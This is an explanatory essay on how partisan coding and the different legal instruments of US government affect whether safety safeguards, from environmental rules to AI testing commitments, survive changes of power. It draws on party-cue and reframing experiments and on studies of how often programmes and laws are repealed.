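# How Party Labels Affect the Survival of Safety Safeguards, from Environmental Rules and Vaccines to AI

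## What is a politically coded safeguard, and what counts as survival?

A safeguard is a rule, test, institution or company commitment meant to prevent a specific harm. Examples include limits on mercury from power stations, vaccine requirements for schoolchildren, and the tests AI companies run before releasing a model to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon. Most safeguards begin as the work of engineers, doctors and lawyers, but voters and politicians later come to see some of them as belonging to one party. This process is called political coding, and its result is a party label.

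The US presidency has passed from one party to the other four times since the start of 2009. It is not obvious how a party label affects a safeguard's survival through such a change, because the label gives the incoming party a reason to repeal the safeguard and the outgoing party a reason to defend it and bring it back later. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, described both forces in a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. He said that once people brand a policy as Democratic, Republicans find it hard to support even if some of them used to, and that a party that opposed a bill when it passed may well attack it on returning to power. He also said that laws last longer when they create groups with a stake in them, when firms make investments that are hard to reverse, and when a party's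 activists care enough to keep watch.

His main example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that Democrats passed without Republican votes. It withstood a decade of attacks and is still law, but during that time Congress removed the penalty for going uninsured, the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to hold down costs. These were some of the parts its designers cared about most, so whether the law survived depends on whether survival means remaining law or keeping those parts.

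### Party votes, opinion gaps and coding

A practice is politically coded when doing it, or even naming it, marks a person as belonging to one side. People who call a policy "partisan" may mean something different, either that one party enacted it alone or that the two parties' voters disagree about it.

Suppose a country has two parties, the Greens and the Golds, and the Greens pass a rule that chemical plants must test their pressure valves every year. They pass it alone because the Golds are boycotting parliament over something unrelated. Nobody outside the industry notices, and a poll finds that voters of both parties like the rule equally well. The rule is not politically coded, even though one party enacted it alone, because there is no opinion gap between the parties' voters.

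In another version of the story, both parties vote for the rule, but Gold voters like it less because more of them work at the plants and lose shifts when the valves come off. This opinion gap is about money. When a manager orders a valve test, his neighbours still learn nothing about how he votes.

In another version of the example, both parties voted for the rule and polls show the same large majorities supporting it, but a Gold leader has spent a year making fun of "valve people". Gold managers keep testing but stop mentioning it in public, and a Gold candidate who brings up valves has to explain herself. The rule has become politically coded without a party-line vote or a gap in private opinion.

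Party-line votes, partisan opinion gaps and politically charged words usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which was responsible when a safeguard falls. The distinction still matters because they need different remedies. Votes from the other party would help with a law that one side passed alone, and a fairer split of the costs might close an opinion gap, but neither does much about a word that people have learned to hear as an insult. A company's own practice can also pick up a political label, even if no legislature has voted on it.

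### Four measures of survival

Survival means continuation after a change of power. The natural way to check it is to ask whether anyone has repealed the safeguard, and that turns out to be a poor test. Four separate things can continue or stop:

- legal force: whether the text still binds anyone
- operation: whether staff, money and procedures still carry it out
- openness and independence: whether outsiders can see the results, and whether the people doing the checking can report bad news without asking permission
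- compliance: whether the plants, hospitals or companies actually do what the safeguard asks

More often than one might expect, a safeguard has legal force but does not operate. Congress can use a spending bill to bar an agency from using its money to enforce a particular rule. *Presidential Transitions* (2024), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, explains that the rule stays in effect but its practical status is "less clear". A safeguard can also fail to operate when the president supports it. Barack Obama signed an order in his first week in office as a step towards closing the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which was still open when the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) appeared fifteen years later.

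A charge on methane shows how an opponent can use the gap. A 2022 statute told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to charge oil and gas facilities for methane emissions above a threshold, starting at $900 a ton. The EPA finished the rule implementing the charge in November 2024. Congress overturned the rule the following March, but the charge itself was still in the statute. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration?* had already pointed out that full repeal would take an act of Congress, and that removing the rule would delay the charge.

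Delay can also weaken a safeguard without repealing it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes deregulatory actions that take effect immediately, such as extended compliance deadlines. Even if a court later finds the process unlawful, some companies will already have benefited. Someone counting only repeals would record the delayed rule as having survived throughout.

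A safeguard is hollowed out when it keeps its name or legal basis but loses staff, enforcement, independence or publication. Hollowing out is much harder to count than repeal. The Brookings piece, which draws on a long-running tracker of federal regulation, covers only formal mechanisms and leaves out cuts to budgets and staff. Any survival rate based on such records will make safeguards look sturdier than they are.

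It is also possible to conclude wrongly that a safeguard has ended. A new name is little evidence of that. The federal AI testing centre has been renamed twice since 2025, and it should be judged by whether it still does the testing. Compliance can also outlast the law. For example, a plant may keep testing its valves after the rule is gone because it already owns the testing rig and its insurer expects the results.

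### How each instrument is undone

Even apart from politics, a safeguard's chances of survival depend on the kind of legal instrument that establishes it. In the United States, Congress passes statutes, federal agencies under the president fill in the details with regulations and guidance, and the fifty states have their own laws. These instruments differ greatly in how quickly they can be changed.

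| Instrument | How a new government, or another party, undoes it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order (a president's directive, mostly to federal agencies) | The next president signs a new order | One day |
| Agency guidance (an agency's account of how it reads or will apply the law) | The agency withdraws it, usually without public consultation | Days to weeks |
| Formal regulation (a binding rule that an agency issues under a statute) | The agency proposes repeal, takes public comments, publishes a reasoned final rule and defends it in court | About a year, by Brookings' estimate, plus any lawsuit |
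| Recent regulation, by way of the Congressional Review Act | Both chambers of Congress pass a resolution by simple majority and the president signs it | About one to five months after an inauguration |
| Statute | Congress passes another statute, which usually needs 60 of 100 senators, and the president signs it | Months at best, often years |
| Appropriation (money that Congress grants year by year) | Congress stops the money or forbids an agency to spend it on a given purpose | The next spending bill; a ban normally lasts one fiscal year |
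| State law | The state legislature repeals it, or Congress overrides it with federal law (pre-emption) | One state session, or as long as a federal statute takes |
| Contract | The parties renegotiate it, let it run out or use a termination clause | A notice period, or the rest of the term |
| A company's own pledge | The company rewrites or withdraws it | One day |

Reversals are routine at the top of the table. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each new president acted within six weeks of taking office. Guidance is little more durable. Tambudzai Charumbira, a researcher quoted in Government Executive (2026), calls it "the low-hanging fruit that every administration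 plucks".

Formal regulations take longer to repeal because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies act, treats repealing a rule as making a new one. According to *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a court will expect the agency to give good reasons for the change. The agency must also address any contradiction between its new view of the facts and its old one, and consider people who relied on the old rule. A safeguard with a detailed factual record is therefore harder to remove, whatever its party label.

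Administrations can get around the ordinary procedure for repealing a rule. A new president can freeze every unfinished rule on the first day, and every president since Ronald Reagan who took over from the other party has done so. Agencies can pull back a finished rule in the few days before its official publication. They can ask a court to pause a lawsuit over a rule while they prepare to replace it. They can also skip public comment for "good cause", an exception that the second Trump administration has tried to stretch. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* describes a memorandum in which the president argued that agencies could repeal certain rules immediately, and a second memorandum, from October 2025, that cut the White House's own review of repeals from a maximum of 120 days to 28, or to 14 in some cases. The one-year figure therefore describes the ordinary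 procedure, and an administration willing to risk losing in court can move faster.

Company pledges, like executive orders, are among the quickest safeguards to undo. In July 2023 leading AI developers agreed voluntary safety commitments with the Biden White House, which a 2024 Brookings review of federal AI policy noted were not legally binding. The same review called AI policy "particularly vulnerable" to a change of president, since the White House had made most of it without Congress. A new president can cancel an executive order, but can only make a company's promise more expensive or embarrassing to keep.

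### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is the one instrument designed for quick reversal. An agency must send each new rule to Congress. Members then have 60 working days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need. If the president signs it, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. The ban's scope is unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* notes that the act leaves the phrase undefined and restricts judicial review, though one federal appeals court has recently read the ban narrowly.

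A president will normally veto a resolution against his own administration's rule, so the act matters mostly just after the White House changes party. Rules that reach Congress in the last 60 working days of a session get a fresh review period in the next one. Congress overturned one rule in the act's first twenty years, 16 in Donald Trump's first term, three under Joe Biden and 22 in 2025. The process can be very quick. Trump signed the first resolution of 2017 on February 14, less than four weeks after his inauguration, according to *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

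An outgoing administration can protect a rule from the Congressional Review Act by finishing it early. For the 2025 transition the cut-off was August 16, 2024, and the Biden administration issued its main climate rules for vehicles and power plants before then. *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) credits the White House office that managed the timing. Its co-author Richard Revesz ran that office, so he is assessing his own work, but the 22 resolutions under the act support his account. Most targeted minor measures, including one about motor vehicles in a single national park. Finishing early did not protect the climate rules from ordinary repeal.

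Issuing a safeguard early also protects it less than it used to. Nine of the 22 resolutions in 2025 targeted actions that agencies had never sent to Congress because nobody had considered them rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Congress's review period for such an action never started, so it never expired. Congress can ask GAO whether an old land-use plan or guidance document was a rule, and if GAO finds that it was, the review period opens, even years after the action. In April 2026, Trump signed a resolution overturning a January 2023 mining ban.

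Congress went further with California's vehicle emission standards. The state can set stricter standards than the federal ones only with a waiver from the EPA. GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian both concluded that the waivers were not rules, but Congress struck down three of them anyway. On December 3, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against another California waiver, on ships in port. Two Republicans opposed the resolution and no Democrat supported it, according to the roll call in Incumbent's *H.J. Res. 210* (2026).

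Revesz and his co-authors think the waiver votes broke the law. Supporters of the wider use, such as Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, reply that agencies should have sent these actions to Congress in the first place (Brugger 2026, *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*). Whoever is right, the wider use can make the loss of guidance harder to reverse. A later president could always restore guidance that an earlier one had withdrawn, but the act bans anything "substantially the same" as guidance Congress has struck down. The GW centre advises agencies to send guidance to Congress when they issue it, so that the time limit for striking it down under the act starts running and then expires.

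### Who has held power since 2009

| President | Party | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | Democratic | January 2009 to January 2017 |
| Donald Trump | Republican | January 2017 to January 2021 |
| Joe Biden | Democratic | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| Donald Trump | Republican | since January 2025 |

At each of these four handovers, the new president's party also controlled both chambers of Congress, which the Congressional Review Act needs to work at full strength. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026, so this alignment will end when the new Congress sits in January 2027, with two years left in Trump's term. Democrats can send him resolutions against his own administration's rules, but he can veto them, as Biden vetoed every such resolution that reached him. Overriding a veto takes two thirds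 of both chambers. Trump will also keep control of executive orders and guidance until January 2029.

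## How does a technical practice acquire a party label, and can new wording remove it?

A technical safeguard usually starts without a party label because few people outside its field have heard of it. It can acquire one when leaders take sides and their voters follow, or when a president adopts the practice and provokes the other party. It can also acquire one when it becomes associated with a cause that is already partisan, or when the remedy conflicts with one side's values. In every case, people who had been ignoring the practice must first notice it.

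### How an issue leaves the experts

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the standard account of that first step in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that most policies are controlled most of the time by a small circle of agency officials, congressional committees and interest groups, which political scientists call a policy subsystem. The circle keeps outsiders away by describing its work in technical and favourable terms, so that nobody else sees a reason to get involved, and by controlling where decisions are made, often in a single friendly committee. While this lasts, policy changes in small steps.

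The circle breaks when people who keep losing inside it take their dispute elsewhere. Nuclear power is one of the book's main examples. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the American nuclear industry and regulated its safety, overseen by one joint committee of Congress. Critics of reactor safety failed to persuade either body, so they went to the courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Each new forum brought press coverage, which turned hostile and drew in more politicians. Congress broke up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee in 1977. By the end of the decade utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern of long stability and sudden upheaval "punctuated equilibrium".

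A safeguard that draws public attention can therefore gain or lose a great deal in a short time. It does not necessarily become partisan, since politicians can fight in public over a dam or an airport without dividing by party. American gun control did become partisan. It was largely a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association at its convention in Cincinnati and shifted its focus from marksmanship and conservation to defending the right to bear arms. The parties later divided over that question.

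*How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad support from both parties for early AI policy, even for the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this support to AI being a new issue without established party cues, settled coalitions or an obvious institutional home. It also lists four things that could set off a partisan split: rival definitions of the problem, the choice of policy tools, which groups take part, and which existing policy area absorbs the issue. If that explanation is right, the early agreement was a poor guide to the future. The nuclear subsystem held together for two decades because powerful people had a stake in keeping it closed, but AI policy had no such subsystem, and nobody had a comparable stake in keeping it bipartisan.

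### Leaders take sides and voters follow

A party cue is information about which party or leader supports a policy, and people use it as a shortcut in judging the policy. In the best-known experiment on party cues, described in *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited 79 students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare. Each read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal, which Cohen had invented in two versions. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps and help with housing. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with partial medical insurance and little else. No existing American programme was more generous than the first or harsher than the second. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans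 supported the proposal, and the other half read the reverse.

The students then rated the proposal from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour):

| Proposal | Average rating by liberals | Average rating by conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

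Liberals preferred a harsh programme backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, while conservatives preferred the generous Republican-backed programme. Across the two versions, backing from their own party raised support by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 points among conservatives.

These students could judge welfare policy on its merits when they saw no party positions. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who saw none preferred the generous proposal to the stringent one, 4.75 to 3.31. Those who learned that Democrats backed the stringent proposal and Republicans the generous one had the opposite preference, whether or not they knew much about welfare. In a third experiment, with 31 conservatives, the students who saw party positions reported reading as closely as the others and remembered as many details, so laziness does not explain the result either. Few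 students noticed the influence. Those in the first experiment rated "what the typical Democrat or Republican believes" 3.25 out of 7 as a reason for their opinion and the details of the proposal 5.71.

According to Cohen, a party cue changes what people think a policy is. A Republican thinks of a job training scheme as people learning skills if he hears that other Republicans support it, and as the government giving money away if he hears that they oppose it. Cohen argues that this can happen only when the policy is open to interpretation and the party seems relevant to it. He expected cues to have little effect on opinions about abortion, where the moral arguments are familiar, or on a choice of kitchenware, where the party seems irrelevant. Obscure technical safeguards are very open to interpretation, because most people have never formed a view of them. But party seems irrelevant to a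 rule on testing pressure valves until a party leader starts mocking it.

The size of the effect calls for some caution because Cohen picked committed partisans, split them into small groups and gave them a near-unanimous cue, along with quotations from politicians. When he removed the quotations and gave 29 liberals only the percentages, the effect was still large for a single statistic. Democratic opposition lowered their support for the generous proposal from 5.20 to 4.07.

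Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could use real cues because Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements about policy at various times. They showed people one or the other and measured how their opinions changed. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and people who knew little about politics were among the most likely to accept his position in either direction. So were self-described conservatives, which would be surprising if "conservative" referred to a set of principles. A follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, found that respondents were less willing to follow Trump in a liberal direction on issues that mattered to them personally, though conservative cues influenced them more on those issues.

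Few voters care personally about how a laboratory tests software or a power station filters its smoke, so a leader should be able to move his supporters towards such a safeguard as easily as away from it. In Cohen's first experiment, students on both political sides rated a proposal higher when it ran against its sponsors' reputation. When Republicans backed the proposal, the generous version scored 4.94 and the stringent one 3.70. The corresponding effect for Democratic backing was weaker, and Cohen had predicted neither, but people may well give more weight to support from a politician who seems to be arguing against his own side's habits.

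### How much the content of a policy matters

In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock ran two experiments on health care policy, varying both the parties' positions and the content of the proposal. Participants, who were given substantial information about the proposal, responded to its content at least as much as to the party cues. He also did not find that the cues stopped people from thinking about the policy. These results suggest that explaining a safeguard can influence opinion even when people know where the parties stand.

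How much people learn about a policy probably explains some of the difference from Cohen's results. In a 2009 experiment, Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about a military intervention in South Korea, giving them only one to three sentences on the reasons for it and the likely casualties. Telling people that the parties were united in support rather than in opposition raised public support by 12% to 22%, depending on what else they had read. Changing the reasons and the casualty figures moved support by 5% to 12%. With so little information, people relied more on the parties. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, tested this more directly. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party cues decide their opinion, while urging them to think harder had no measurable effect.

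*Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) found that arguments persuaded partisans just as well when their own leader took the opposite view. It tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some participants that their side's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's opposition can still reduce support overall. Suppose that a good argument raises support for a safeguard by four points, and that a leader's opposition lowers it by ten. The argument adds its four points either way, but with the leader opposed, support ends up six points below where it started.

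Bullock's participants read several paragraphs about a policy before giving an opinion, but almost no voters do that for a technical safeguard such as an emissions standard. More often they hear its name, a one-sentence description and a politician's views, which is closer to what Berinsky's participants had. Good explanations are likely to have less influence on voters than on officials, judges and business managers, who have to read about the policy anyway.

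### A president adopts the practice and the opposition reacts

A leader's support may also put off the other party's voters. The best evidence comes from climate change, on which Republican voters have become much more sceptical since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure this scepticism, yearly from 1986 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014, and compared it with an automated analysis of news coverage. Scepticism followed the messages that politicians from both parties, especially Democrats, sent through the news. Merkley and Stecula concluded that prominent Democrats had caused a backlash by speaking up for climate science.

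Polls and news coverage can move together for other reasons, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The experiment supported the view that party cues can cause scepticism, but it cannot establish how much of a thirty-year trend those cues account for.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compares views on climate change and evolution, two questions on which scientists agree and many conservatives do not. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution. A dislike of scientists would not produce this pattern. Politicians and commentators were arguing about climate change but said little about evolution, and people's doubts about evolution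 presumably came from elsewhere, such as church.

What would help a safeguard's supporters depends on which politicians turned Republican voters against it. If those voters were mostly following Republican politicians, supporters need some of those politicians on their side. If they were mostly reacting against Democrats, it would help for Democratic leaders to say less, even though the safeguard would lose the attention and money that a famous champion brings. Merkley and Stecula's results favour the second explanation more than most earlier work did. But in real news coverage voters nearly always hear both kinds of message together, because a president who adopts a technical practice gives the other party's politicians a reason to respond.

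This sequence does not always run to the end. In May 2026 Axios reported that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI had grown from one point in 2024 to 12. The gap for Anthropic, a rival AI company, was one point, even though it had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The public dispute had not given the company's reputation a party label, at least within those few months.

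### Partisan company and unwelcome remedies

A practice can acquire a party label without any leader mentioning it if people know it as part of something they already associate with one party. Laws and surveys on AI often bundle several measures together. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair". They were also less supportive of bias audits in hiring, taxes on companies' use of robots and easier immigration for AI developers. The party gap on safe, robust and fair systems was almost the same size as the gap on immigration. An official who would welcome a test for dangerous malfunctions but distrusts federal rules about fairness cannot express both views in one answer, so this survey cannot separate opposition to safety regulation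 from opposition to the other goals in the same question.

Voters also seem to group safety measures with measures against bias. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey in Germany and the United States, supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to favour all four kinds of AI moderation it asked about, which included measures for safety and against bias. The paper interprets this as voters taking cues from their parties. That may be right, but the same values could also shape both people's choice of party and their opinion about moderation. Much of the evidence on AI has this weakness, because a survey can record a gap between parties, but finding the cause takes an experiment that varies the cue or the wording.

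People may also reject a practice because they dislike what it would require of them or of the government. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people who dislike the usual remedy for a problem will doubt the problem itself. In one of their experiments, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, and then read about a policy to address it. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans accepted the estimate when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' belief did not depend on the remedy. A later experiment found a similar effect on the left. Supporters of gun control were more inclined to play down violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was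 looser gun laws.

The jump from 22% to 55% is large, but each percentage probably comes from a few dozen people, because the experiments had 120 to 188 participants each, split by party and by type of remedy. Campbell and Kay say only that solution aversion may explain part of Republican scepticism.

If Campbell and Kay are right, opposition to a safeguard can spread to the facts behind it. Someone who hates the idea of a new federal regulator has a motive to doubt that what it would regulate is dangerous, and more evidence of danger may not do much to persuade them. Campbell and Kay's experiment changed the remedy from a tax to new technology, rather than describing the same tax in friendlier language. It therefore did not test whether better wording wins over sceptics, though people often take it as proof that it does.

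### Removing the label

The clearest case of a harmful label involves light bulbs. In *Political ideology affects energy-efficiency attitudes and choices* (2013), Dena Gromet, Howard Kunreuther and Richard Larrick gave about 200 people money to buy either an ordinary bulb or an efficient one, and told them how much electricity the efficient bulb would save. Some were offered the efficient bulb with a sticker that said "Protect the Environment". When the efficient bulb cost more than the ordinary one, conservatives were less likely to buy it with the sticker than without. When the two cost the same, nearly everyone bought the efficient bulb, with or without the sticker.

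The bulb choice was a real purchase, so it is better evidence than a survey answer, and it supports leaving out a partisan reason when there is a good practical one. But the setting favors a practical argument. The buyer gets a lower electricity bill, can keep his choice private, and hears no politician linking the bulb to a party. Many safeguards burden the people who carry them out and benefit somebody else, so a practical argument will not always be available.

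Another approach keeps the moral argument but appeals to different values. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer noted that environmental campaigners mostly talk about harm and care, which move liberals more than conservatives. After conservatives read a message about purity instead, which described pollution as contamination of the body and the land, their environmental attitudes were close to those of liberals. Feinberg and Willer found similar effects on other issues in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015). For instance, conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after an argument about patriotism, and liberals to military spending after an argument about fairness. But when Feinberg and Willer asked people to write something that would persuade the other side, most appealed to their own side's values.

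Larger tests have been less encouraging. *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath, 2016) presented climate policy to Americans as good for the economy, for communities or for health, and found that none of these framings did better than the usual arguments about climate risk. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One of the 11 appealed to purity, authority and loyalty, much as Feinberg and Willer would advise. The largest gains were 2.3% in belief in climate change and 2.6% in support for climate policy, and the benefits were largely confined to people who were not already sceptics. None of the 11 persuaded people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

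This may be partly because new wording can remove only some sources of a label. Removing a sticker works when the label comes from association with a partisan cause, as with the light bulb. If one side objects to the remedy itself, such as a tax, the remedy has to change, because a new name will probably stop helping the first time an opponent attacks the tax in a speech. Wording helps even less when the label comes from leaders. Cohen's students read the same description of a programme, but their opinions of it depended on who supported it. Renaming a safeguard therefore leaves the cue in place if its prominent supporters stay the same. Changing the cue would require different sponsors, preferably from the party that people expect to object.

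### From minutes to years

Nearly all these experiments measure an opinion or a small purchase within minutes of a message, and researchers who check again later often find that little of the effect remains. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Americans discuss a political issue with a chatbot that posed as a member of one party. When the chatbot claimed to be from the other party but agreed with the participant, the gap in participants' warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 11%. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, that effect had disappeared, as had all the others but one. People whose chatbot had posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them still saw that party as further from their own position on the issue than the comparison group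 did. The conversations had not noticeably shifted people's own views on the issue in any condition.

Experiments on a single message do not include the years of political dispute that a safeguard has to survive. During those years, opponents answer every new argument, often by renaming the safeguard, and supporters gain or lose control of agencies. Voters also do not decide directly whether a safeguard is repealed or an agency keeps its inspectors. A safeguard can therefore keep its budget after losing public support, or lose its staff while it is still popular with both parties' voters.

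Evidence from real reforms is rarer and more relevant. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, by Němčok, Wass and Vesa, examines two structural reforms in Finland that cut back welfare programmes. Citizens generally like such programmes, yet parties that cut them often lose little support at elections. The study found that voters' preferences moved towards the measures that their preferred parties had introduced. If the same happens with safeguards, polls taken before a change of government will overstate how well popularity protects a rule, because many of the new government's voters may stop wanting the rule once their party opposes it.

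## Do laws, programmes and orders die when the other party takes power?

Political scientists have also counted how often new governments undo the policies they inherit. One prediction is that a change of power ends the losing side's policies. A competing prediction is that most survive, because the party that enacted a policy defends it to protect its reputation, and the American system gives defenders many ways to block a repeal. A majority in either chamber of Congress can block one, and 41 of the 100 senators or a president with a veto usually can too.

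The counts give some support to both predictions, and a good deal depends on what the researchers treated as an ending.

### Federal programmes since 1971

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed 2,059 federal programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that 197 of them died. The paper tested a long-held assumption among scholars that government programmes hardly ever die. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* had found that even when an agency closed, its programmes moved to another part of the bureaucracy.

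That is fewer than one in ten, but the raw share is misleading because it counts a programme that the researchers watched for thirty years the same as one they watched for two. A hazard rate corrects for this by measuring the chance that something that has lasted until the start of a given year ends during that year. If five of 100 programmes end in their first year, the hazard rate for that year is 5%. If the rate stays the same, 5% of the remaining 95 end in the second year, and so on.

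In each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of either dying or changing form, which adds up to between 34% and 40% of programmes over the decade. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite the same study for a death rate of about 1% a year over those ten years, which then slowly declines. So a programme was several times more likely to change form than to die.

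Berry, Burden and Howell then tested whether these rates changed when the party that held the majority at a programme's enactment later lost seats. In their model, a loss of ten percentage points multiplies the risk by about 2.3 for a new programme and about 1.7 for a ten-year-old one. These figures come from two coefficients, 8.46 for seat loss as a share of all seats and −0.34 for seat loss multiplied by the programme's age in years. The calculation is e^(8.46 × 0.10) for the new programme and e^((8.46 − 0.34 × 10) × 0.10) for the ten-year-old one.

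| Age of programme | Combined coefficient | Risk after a ten-point seat loss is multiplied by | A yearly risk of 4.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 8.46 | 2.3 | 10.5% |
| 5 years | 6.76 | 2.0 | 8.8% |
| 10 years | 5.06 | 1.7 | 7.5% |

A ten-point loss is about 43 seats in the House of Representatives, which would be a heavy defeat. Even so, a new programme facing a yearly risk of 10.5% has about an 80% chance of getting through a two-year Congress unchanged. By the same calculation, the effect of seat losses disappears when a programme is about 25 years old.

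A change in the president's party made little difference. This fits how the United States funds programmes, since a president who dislikes one usually needs Congress to end it. The date of an inauguration is therefore a poor guide to when a spending programme is in danger, although it matters a great deal for executive orders and the Congressional Review Act. The danger comes as the programme's sponsors lose seats, which can happen in a midterm election under a friendly president.

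There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to safeguards. First, spending programmes, unlike a limit on mercury emissions, send money to particular places, which gives members of Congress a reason to protect them. Second, age may protect programmes less than it appears to. Suppose that half of all programmes are sturdy, with a 2% yearly risk of being ended, and half are weak, with a 10% risk. The average risk starts at 6%. After ten years it is 4.4% among the survivors, because most of the weak programmes have gone, even though no individual programme's risk has fallen. Some of the decline in risk with age could come from this sorting, in which case keeping a weak safeguard alive for ten years would not make it sturdy.

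### Why Congress seldom repeals a law

Formal repeal is rarer than alteration. In their book on repeal, *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years into five types: new laws, amendments, reauthorisations, spending bills and repeals. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after Ragusa and Birkhead allowed for many other features of the bills.

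In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa gives reasons why laws are hard to repeal. A repeal leaves little to bargain over. Someone drafting a new law can fund a bridge or add an exemption to win enough members' support, but a repeal offers only a choice between the current law and whatever came before. Repeal also gets harder over time, because a law creates groups that benefit from it and will fight to keep it, while the gains from repeal are usually spread thinly over everyone else.

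His remaining reason is that parties protect their brands. A party's reputation on an issue helps all its candidates, including those who did nothing to earn it, so members have a shared interest in protecting it. When opponents try to repeal a law that is part of that reputation, the party that passed it resists, whether or not repeal would improve policy, to keep its commitment to its supporters and deny the other side a victory. American institutions favour whoever wants to block a change, so a party with enough votes to obstruct can often save a law it could no longer pass.

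This is the clearest theoretical argument that a party label protects a safeguard, but the evidence for it is indirect. All three reasons predict that repeals will fail more often than other bills, so the count of bills cannot show which of them is at work. A brand also gives the other party something to gain from attacking the safeguard, and Ragusa and Birkhead's results on timing show when it is likely to try.

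LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a study of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, which the researchers compiled from newspapers and historical reference works because no official list exists. Their model estimates how long a law lasts before repeal, much as a medical study estimates how long patients live after surgery. Laws were more likely to be repealed as the coalition that had passed them lost office. But the two largest influences were the current majority party's unity and its time out of power. Repeals were more likely when the majority was united and when it had just come out of a long period in the minority, during which it had built up a list of laws it wanted to undo.

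Each of these conditions strengthened the other's effect. Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades of rarely controlling either. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in their unity, roughly the typical difference between one Congress and another, would have slightly more than tripled the probability of repeal (an increase of 208%). For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous ten years, the same rise had no effect. The Republican majorities of the late 1990s did repeal several landmark laws, including Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash welfare programme, and the national speed limit. Whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress only weakly predicted repeal. Ragusa and Birkhead also found little sign that Congress repeals laws because they work badly.

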